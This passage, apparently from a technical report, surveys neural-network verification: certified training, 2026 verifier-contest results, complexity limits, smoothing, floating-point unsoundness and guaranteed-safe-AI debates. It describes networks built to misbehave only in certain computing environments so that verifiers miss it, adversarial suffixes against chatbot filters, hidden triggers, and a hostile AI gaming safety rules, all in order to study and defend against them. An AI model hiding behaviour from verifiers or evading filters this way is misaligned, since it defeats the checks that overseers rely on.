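Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, which can be small even if a worse input exists or the bounds are very loose. Certified training lowers the right-hand side, the loss computed from bounds on the network's scores over the whole neighbourhood of an image. It adjusts the weights until the bounds show that the correct label scores highest throughout the neighbourhood. The worst-case loss can't exceed the loss computed from the bounds, so a small enough value proves that the correct label scores highest for every input in that image's neighbourhood.

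Interval bounds are the loosest kind, but they train better networks than tighter bounds do. De Palma attributes this to interval bounds being relatively smooth and continuous, which makes them easier to optimise. The best current methods combine interval bounds with an attack. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the left and right sides of the inequality. Developers then verify the trained network with branch and bound.

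Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen, an organiser of the contest, trained with MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. An ε of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two of the 255 steps in a standard image file. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

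| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

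Making a network certifiable greatly reduces its accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy have long exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10. At an ε of 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps and is hard to see, a certifiable network mislabels more than two in five unaltered photographs and has a certificate for only about a third. Few people would accept these rates in a product.

Verification can also be too slow to show which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier left 14.3% of its images undecided. The wide network may still be the more robust of the two, because its certified accuracy would be 74.6% if all of those images were robust, compared with at most 72.6% for the normal network.

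Training methods are hard to compare because developers can trade certified accuracy for ordinary accuracy by changing a method's settings, yet most papers report only one choice of settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each method automatically to map the whole trade-off and found that no method was best everywhere. They also found that many published results were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at large ε.

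De Palma improved the trade-off between robustness and accuracy by training a certifiable network to imitate the internal activations of an adversarially trained one. The resulting networks had much better certified robustness than the ones they imitated. De Palma writes that certifiable networks still have a worse trade-off than networks whose robustness is based only on attacks.

### What verifiers can prove today

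The 2026 contest took place in Lisbon in July. Thirteen tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances and 6 extended benchmarks with another 245. Fewer participants had voted for the extended benchmarks. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, such as 20 seconds for small text classifiers. The organisers ran every tool on cloud computers of equal cost.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored zero. A guess therefore raised a tool's expected score only if it had more than about a 94% chance of being right. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total on the regular benchmarks.

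| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Solved, of 3,373 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | a mixture of most methods | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92.1%) | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79.4%) | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78.2%) | 94 |
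| 5 | NNV | exact and approximate sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59.0%) | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 (46.0%) | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won on the extended benchmarks, with the maximum of 600 points. Of the instances it solved on the regular ones, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Vibecheck is notable for its origin. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, a co-author of the ACAS Xu collision study, created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it finished within 3% of the winner's score.

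The 93.8% isn't an estimate of how often verification succeeds in practice. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. It solved 90.9% of the rest. But the proposers of some benchmarks had removed the instances that simple methods could prove, which made the contest harder than it would have been with a random sample of instances. Of the 209 instances α,β-CROWN didn't solve, 77 came from a benchmark of vision transformers and 40 from one of image classifiers with 100 classes.

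The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, but some of those allow only a single pixel to change. On the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters, it proved only 123 of 200, although each colour value could change by only one step. Most language models are also transformers. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove, which also depends on the type of network and how much of the input can vary.

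The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances. It received full points because nobody found a counterexample, but this does not confirm that the proofs are correct. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the instances on which a strong attack succeeded, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

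In 2025 the contest had the same scoring, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and solved 2,575 regular instances. The rise to 3,164 a year later doesn't measure progress, because the benchmarks changed. The organisers have suggested adding fixed benchmarks so that progress can be measured.

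SobolBox, which estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, received 55 of the 62 penalties that year. It is unsound by design because it can report that a property is true without ruling out every counterexample. Tools that are sound in theory can still give wrong answers because of programming mistakes or rounding errors. To catch these, the 2026 contest included properties with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on these properties, and NeuralSAT received eight.

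The penalty counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Running the network exposes a bad counterexample immediately, but a false proof can go unnoticed until someone finds an input that refutes it. In the long term, the organisers want to require verifiers to output their proofs. A separate, much simpler program could then check each step.

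## What stands in the way of verifying large and deployed networks

The best verifier in the 2026 contest solved 93.8% of its instances, but none of those networks resembled a chatbot. Some of the obstacles to verifying systems like chatbots are mathematical limits that better tools will not remove. Others are shortcomings of current methods or consequences of how people build and run networks.

### Worst-case hardness

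*Reluplex* (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Here the solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once.

Bollig presents a version of the proof that turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

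1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. For "not A", the network uses 1 − a instead of a. A network that adds up one such expression for each of k clauses outputs k exactly when every clause holds. Extra units make sure that each input is 0 or 1, using the fact that ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) equals 0.5 only at those two values. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such a network can output k would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. Since 3SAT is itself NP-complete, no such verifier exists unless P = NP.

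Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete. Most complexity theorists expect that some true statements of this kind have no short proof. If they are right, some certificates would be too long to check.

These results rule out a verifier that always gives an answer, on every network, in reasonable time, but they allow a fast verifier that sometimes fails to decide. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes one example, Lipschitz certification. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the gap between a network's top score and another score can change as the input changes. If the gap is 3 and L is 10, a change of size 0.2 can't close it, because the gap can shrink by at most 10 × 0.2 = 2. The verifier computes L once from the weights, and each check then takes milliseconds. Researchers have scaled the method to models with billions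 of parameters. But the same L has to hold for all inputs, so it is often much larger than necessary near any particular one, and many robust inputs get no certificate.

Despite these results, some networks can be easy to verify. Bollig shows that linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time when there are no ReLUs. A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the stated range causes no difficulty either. If only 20 ReLUs can change sign, there are at most 2²⁰ (about a million) linear problems to solve, however large the network is. NP-completeness is therefore no argument against Christiano's hope of training models to be easy to verify. A better argument is that certified training has so far greatly reduced accuracy.

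Recurrent networks face a stricter limit. A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and stores information about earlier symbols in a list of numbers called its hidden state. Bollig proves that no algorithm can always decide whether some sequence makes such a network's output reach a given threshold. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. The problem is to decide, given two lists of strings, whether some sequence of positions spells the same text from both lists. A probabilistic automaton, a simple machine that moves between states at random, can treat the two texts as binary fractions and accept with probability exactly ½ only if they match. A recurrent network can simulate this automaton, so a general verifier for recurrent networks would solve Post's problem.

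This proof depends on sequences of unlimited length and numbers of unlimited precision. If sequences have a maximum length, a recurrent network is equivalent to a finite collection of ordinary networks, so verification is decidable. Verification is also decidable if every hidden unit can only output 0 or 1, because the hidden state then has finitely many values.

Nobody knows whether a general decision procedure exists for networks that use smooth functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Bollig shows that, for a rich specification language and a particular set of these functions, the question is equivalent to Tarski's unsolved exponential function problem. Bound propagation still gives sound proofs for such networks, so a negative answer would rule out only a complete verifier.

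### Language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, can in their general form carry out any computation, so verifying them with no limit on text length is also undecidable in general. A deployed chatbot accepts only texts up to some maximum length, so a verifier could in principle try them all, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model needs, in the worst case, one query for every allowed input. If it skips a single text, it can't distinguish a model that misbehaves only on that text from one that never misbehaves, because both give the same answers to all the other queries. This proven limit explains why no amount of querying would rule out the hash trigger. To avoid this limit, a verifier has to look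 inside the model or restrict the inputs to a set with a structure it can exploit.

The methods for verifying image classifiers from their internals don't transfer easily to language models. They prove a property of all images within a small distance of a photograph, but distance is a poor guide to whether two texts mean the same thing. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while replacing half the words with synonyms may leave it unchanged. A verifier can instead consider small changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but most of the resulting lists don't correspond to any text. Another problem, according to Agarwal and colleagues, is that training a language model to have a small Lipschitz constant blurs attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer pick out the earlier tokens that matter.

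One proposal is to translate a transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states in which each step from one state to another has a symbol and a weight. The machine scores a text by multiplying the weights along each path that spells it and adding up the results. Well-known algorithms can test whether two such machines are equivalent and check some of their properties.

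The translation has two steps:

1. Attention computes a weighted average over all earlier tokens. A recurrent network can compute the same average by keeping running totals, so the researchers first rewrite the transformer as a recurrent network.
2. They then build a table with a row for every possible beginning p of a text and a column for every possible ending s. The entry is the network's output on p followed by s. By a theorem from 1961, an automaton with d states can reproduce the outputs exactly if the table has rank d, which means that all its rows are combinations of d of them. If the rank is too high, the method keeps the r most important patterns and gets an approximate automaton with r states, along with a bound on the error.

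With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings limited to two tokens each, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Filling it means running the model on every text of up to four tokens, but the stated guarantee covers only texts of up to two, which could all be tried directly in 2.5 billion runs. As it stands, the method takes more computation than the exhaustive search it is meant to replace, although the automaton could afterwards answer many questions. The translation also covers only one layer of attention, whereas large language models have dozens. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential growth in computation has kept them from trying the method on real transformers. They suggest sampling the table or exploiting the structure of attention, but have not shown that either would work at a useful length.

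Certified results for text are still modest. Bollig knows of only a few works on verifying transformers, and those cited in the lecture notes deal with robustness. Kaulen and colleagues list at least two contest tools that accept transformers, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, but the contest's text classifiers and vision transformers are tiny.

Some guarantees cover a filter placed in front of a chatbot rather than the chatbot itself. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defence against attackers who append a string to a harmful request so that the filter no longer recognises it. The system removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d, and runs the filter on every version. It blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one version is the original request, so the system is certain to block the attack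 whenever the filter would have blocked the original. The proof holds for a filter of any size, but it covers only added text. An attacker can still reword the request, and the proof does not cover how the chatbot answers requests that get through.

### Certificates with a chance of error

Randomised smoothing scales to large networks because it treats them as black boxes. It avoids the limit on black-box verifiers by changing the classifier and allowing a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

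The method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the original classifier f on every noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. The result is a new, smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

Suppose f labels noisy copies of x "dog" with probability p, where p is more than ½. Then g also says "dog" for every image within a distance

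R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind (the square root of the summed squares of all the changes), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the f that is easiest to attack. This f outputs "dog" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other, and the attacker moves x straight towards the boundary. If noisy copies of x land on the "dog" side with probability p, x is at a distance of σ Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and the attacker must move it that far to reduce the probability to ½. Every other classifier with the same p is at least as hard to attack, so R is valid regardless of how f works internally.

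Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates a lower bound by sampling. A common choice is 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If all the copies get the same label, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This gives R ≈ 3.8σ, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. Ten times as many samples would raise it only to about 4.3σ. More noise also increases the radius, but makes the images harder to recognise. With a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate, up to ten in 10,000 could be false on average.

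In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used smoothing on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise that smoothing adds before classifying the image. The photographs are much larger than those in CIFAR-10, and the networks were far too large for the exact verifiers of the time. But a radius of 0.5 is small, because a change of that size spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels alters each colour value by about a third of one step out of 255.

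The certificate holds only for the smoothed classifier, so a developer who wants the guarantee must also run the network many times for each image in deployment. Sampling can make the chance of error arbitrarily small, but not zero.

Conformal prediction is another statistical method. Kaulen and colleagues report that the contest tool NNV includes a version based on it, which handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The method runs the network on random inputs and calculates a range that will contain its output on a further random input with, say, 99% probability. This gives average-case reliability but no guarantee for any particular input, whereas a correct smoothing certificate covers every input within its radius, including one that an attacker has chosen.

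### The network on paper and the running program

Most verifiers prove something about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Real computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. A computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ therefore gets 2⁵³ again, and the order of a sum can change its result:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

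2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

Every unit in a network adds up a long list of products. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes together, and it can vary from one run to the next.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs showing that floating-point error made two verifiers unsound. A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this is not enough to guarantee that the verifier's results hold for the program that runs the network.

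The two sums above show why. A verifier that follows the first order finds that 2⁵³ + 1 lies between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, so its final range is 0 to 2, which includes both possible answers. A verifier that follows the second order never has to round, so its range contains only 1, the true sum, and misses the 0 that a program adding in the first order outputs. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds can fail in this way whenever the program may add in any order, and that zonotopes and the linear bounds used by CROWN share the problem. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find the extreme results. The researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general, but have not proved it.

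The researchers then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on networks for recognising handwritten digits that they had built to misbehave in some computing environments but not others. Each network labelled 98% of test images correctly in its normal mode and almost none when the hidden behaviour was active. One network could be switched between the two modes just by changing the number of images processed together from one to ten. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four kinds of network. One of those kinds did not misbehave in any environment the researchers tried, although it could in principle.

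In these attacks, the attacker controlled the weights. Murray's results suggest that networks nobody has tampered with are much safer. He found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, even though the certifier calculates in exact arithmetic and has been formally verified. But the certified distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3, a search found none. When Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors large, the search found 24 false certificates among 9,549 for the digit classifier, and higher rates for the other two. The search was incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher.

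Murray also offers a partial repair. His certifier calculates how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the certified distance, and issues a certificate only if

gap > L × ε + rounding allowance

At 64-bit precision, the allowance removed no certificates. At 32 bits, certified accuracy fell from 95.4% to 95.3% for the digit classifier and from 36.0% to 27.5% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The certifier correctly issued no certificates for the altered networks. It also certified nothing at 16 bits, a precision common for language models, and it doesn't cover specialised chips that don't follow the standard rules.

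Verifying the actual program code is a more direct approach, but so far it works only on small networks. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight general software verifiers on 912 problems. Without added models of the mathematical library functions, CBMC gave the most correct answers (371) but also 121 wrong ones. Among the tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC solved the most problems, but only 162.

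It has been proven that a certificate for a network's mathematical description need not hold for the program that runs it. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound for a running program if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order, with the same precision and rounding. A developer who controls the hardware can arrange this, but the system becomes slower or less flexible, and the certificate holds only for that setup.

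### Networks written to be proved

Another way to avoid these obstacles is to write a network's weights instead of training them. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a plain-language specification and write a short program that sets every weight of a small network, without training data. They tried to prove that each network, running in 32-bit arithmetic, gives exactly the right output for every input in a stated domain.

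They succeeded for 12 of 15 networks. One of these computes the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. The language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was off by one day until the researchers corrected it. Of the other three networks, one is a tax calculator that is provably within $1.90 of the right amount, and two work on noisy data for which no exact answer exists.

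The proofs rely on a condition that makes the order of addition irrelevant. The 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. Suppose a unit's weights, inputs and constant are all whole numbers, and that

|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |b| ≤ 2²⁴

for every allowed input. Then no partial sum can exceed 2²⁴ in any order, so the computer never rounds. With weights of 3, −5 and 2, inputs of up to 10 and no constant, for example, the sum is at most 100. The same reasoning works for short binary fractions such as 3/8, because the researchers can count in eighths instead of ones. If every unit in every layer meets the condition, running the network on every input is a proof, whichever order the computer uses.

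Some domains have too many inputs to test them all, but the networks' simple structure makes shortcuts possible. One network checks 16-digit card numbers with the Luhn checksum, a rule that catches typing errors. There are 10¹⁶ such numbers, but as the network adds up the digits it can reach only 145 internal states, and checking those took a tenth of a second. Another network finds genes in DNA and is recurrent, the type for which verification is undecidable in general. This one has only three reachable states, so the researchers could certify it for DNA of any length.

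The proofs also show where a network stops working. A network for shortest paths passed every test on maps of up to 200 points, but the proof implied that it would fail at distances above 4,096, and it did. In another experiment, researchers changed one weight at a time, and 567 of the changes made a network inexact. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of these changes, while the proofs caught all of them.

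To check that the method didn't depend on familiar examples, they generated 30 new specifications and gave each to a fresh session of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They certified 25 of the first attempts as exact. The other five, all tax schedules, came within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar tested. But the 30 tasks came from only four familiar families, so the results show little about unfamiliar kinds of problem.

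None of this carries over to networks trained on data, because training produces weights that use all the available digits. A weight of 0.7 is stored as 11,744,051/2²⁴. Multiplying it by an input of 3 gives about 35 million in units of 1/2²⁴, which is more than twice the limit. For such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead calculate the largest possible rounding error layer by layer and check that the output clears its threshold by more than that error. This worked for a small network that recognizes Roman numerals, where the margin was 57 times the possible error. In a deep trained network, the possible error grows with every layer, and the correct answer may score only slightly higher than the others.

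A larger difficulty than rounding is that trained networks usually lack a simple structure for a proof to use. The shortcuts work because the language model gave each network such a structure. Small whole-number weights wouldn't be enough, since verification remains hard even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Developers also can't count on training to find the solutions that the language model wrote. On the card checksum, the same architecture did no better than guessing after training on 10 million examples, although training did succeed in producing a perfect checker for completed Sudoku grids.

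Bhattacharjee and colleagues have not certified any transformer. They concede that an ordinary program is simpler where a complete rule exists, but they see uses for written networks on chips that run only neural networks and as exact parts inside larger trained models.

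## Verifying what a model produces instead of the model

Developers can avoid many of the obstacles to verifying a network by instead proving things about its outputs, such as programs, plans or mathematical proofs. The model can then be huge, unreliable or even hostile, because every output has to pass a check before anyone uses it.

### A small checker for an untrusted producer

This works when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

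147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole spent years of spare time finding the two factors, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying. The check works the same way whether the factors came from Cole, a language model or a lucky guess.

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof-writing one of the best uses of language models. If a model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a checker can be only a few hundred lines long, so people need to understand the checker but not the proof.

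Mathematicians now rely on computer checking for proofs that are too long to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines in the language Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers have accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, though no human has read it.

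But a checker can't detect that someone has proved the wrong statement. If a person wants the factors of Cole's number and checks only the multiplication, the answer "1 × 147,573,952,589,676,412,927" passes. Novaknown reports that in October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. Someone still has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. The statement is one line for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it can be many pages long for a program.

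Bugs can also occur in code that the proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with automatically generated inputs and found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needs to run.

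One way to shrink this unproved remainder is to verify the machine code that the processor executes, which removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. Such a proof still relies on a model of the processor.

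### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification startup Theorem that applied output checking to existing software. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. They turned each test into a statement about all inputs:

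for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion

An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects always to hold. Fuzzing could not cover every possible input under 64 MB, because there are more than 10^150,000,000 of them.

Claude wrote no-crash proofs for open-source libraries, and the core of the proof checker Rocq checked them. The proofs cover 239 entry points (places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library) in 123 libraries and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000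 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a simpler design than x86. They don't cover other ways of calling the libraries, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Claude proved a stronger result for the version of zlib in the Linux kernel, showing that it follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This was possible because a precise standard already existed.

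For comparison, Anthropic cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison somewhat understates the seL4 work, because its proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, a much stronger property than not crashing. Still, a few weeks for 123 libraries is a very large drop in the effort that proof requires.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Modelling is manageable for software because people designed the processor and wrote down what each instruction does, but nobody has a comparable description of a patient or an economy.

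### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance from software to actions in the physical world. They call any approach "guaranteed safe AI" if it combines three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

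This approach differs from verifying a network alone because it uses a world model. Without one, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, such as a picture to a label, while most safety requirements concern what happens afterwards. Bak and Tran's study of aircraft collisions, for example, needed a model of how the aircraft move. The AI itself can stay a black box if the verifier can show that its outputs are safe.

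A car heading for a stationary obstacle makes a simple example. Every half second, a neural network chooses how hard to accelerate.

- **World model:** the car obeys the ordinary laws of motion, and full braking reduces its speed by at least 8 metres per second every second.
- **Safety specification:** the car never hits the obstacle.
- **Verifier:** before each action, a short program checks whether the car could still stop afterwards. If it couldn't, the program brakes fully instead.

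At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs at most v²/16 metres to stop. If the network asks for an acceleration of a, the car covers v/2 + a/8 metres in the next half second and reaches a speed of v + a/2. The program therefore allows the action only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ v/2 + a/8 + (v + a/2)²/16

At a speed of 20 and a requested acceleration of 2, the right-hand side is 10 + 0.25 + 27.56, or about 37.8 metres. The program therefore allows the acceleration at 40 metres. At 35 metres it blocks the acceleration, and full braking stops the car within 25 metres.

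The proof is by induction. If the car has enough room to stop at the start, it always will have enough, because every allowed action leaves enough room and full braking never uses more than the room available. This holds for any length of time and any network, including one trained to crash the car.

The safety guarantee does not hold on a wet road where the brakes are only half as strong. The program would still allow the car to accelerate at 40 metres from the obstacle. Half a second later, the car would be 29.75 metres away and travelling at 21 metres per second. It would need 55 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second (50 km/h). Engineers could put the weaker brakes into the model, but the program would then require 65 metres before allowing the same acceleration, even on a dry road, and ice could still cause a crash.

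### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that guarantees of this kind are out of reach for the most important problems. He wrote that researchers will not get strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world, and at best will get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Engineers' figures for a drone's crash risk, for example, are estimates, usually based on past results. He also thought the worst threats from AI were too complex to model. To decide whether a new DNA sequence could harm people, a verifier would need a model of how the sequence interacts with human biology.

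Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the framework only moves the problem into the world model. The car example supports his objection. The proof needs only school algebra, and the hard part is knowing how well the brakes will work, which the proof can't establish.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex, and gave three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A system proved safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

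(1 − ε)ⁿ

With half-second steps and an ε of one in a million, the car is safe for an hour with a probability of at least 99.3%. For a thousand hours the bound falls below 0.1%, which is no assurance. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. But ε has to be estimated from observation, so the rule of three limits how small anyone can show it to be. This reply builds Dickson's complaint into the guarantee without resolving it, and the problem Hatfield-Dodds described now applies to ε.

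A model can also allow for everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. This deals with the unpredictability of people, but it limits what the system can do. A car that has to be safe whatever pedestrians do can only crawl past a busy pavement. A chatbot is limited even more, because almost any advice could end in harm if readers might react to it in any way at all.

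The second reply is that an AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Two problems weaken this argument. The AI's model may exist only in its weights, where nobody can check it. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the best answer to Hatfield-Dodds. Moving the problem into the world model is useful if engineers can then inspect, test and argue about the stated strength of the brakes. But making the assumptions explicit doesn't show that they are true, so this reply doesn't refute Dickson's argument.

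Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, answered Dickson directly. He pointed out that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have built reliable models on top of them. People cross millions of bridges every day, some of them centuries old, which hardly fits the description of a rough approximation over a short period. Nor does a long-term guarantee require a long simulation. For a weight on a spring, the total energy E stays constant:

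E = ½mv² + ½kx²

Here m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The weight can therefore never be farther than √(2E/k) from that point, however long it swings. The proof about the car has no time limit either. Dickson's "short periods" is too pessimistic when a designer can find such a quantity, but one critic doubted that any such simplification exists for complex systems built from neural networks.

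Another critic replied that knowing the laws of physics is of limited help, because nobody could work out the details of how water freezes from particle physics alone, without experiments to guide the approximations. The same critic's more serious objection was that the rules for building bridges work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still falls down, and a hostile AI would be good at that search. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably fail against such an adversary. He proposed proving safety against every attack available to a specified class of adversaries, which again requires a model that includes all of those attacks.

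Omohundro's strongest reply was to choose things that are easier to prove. He wanted machines that make DNA to refuse any sequence without a cryptographic signature from a body that had approved it, and to use hardware that erases its keys if anyone tampers with it. The proof would be about electronics and cryptography rather than which DNA sequences are safe, so it would need no model of human biology. Dickson's argument doesn't apply to proposals like this, although people would still have to decide which sequences to approve. The proposal also gives up on proving that the AI behaves safely in general, and Omohundro conceded that an AI that hid and built its own infrastructure could be a huge problem.

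### ARIA's change of direction

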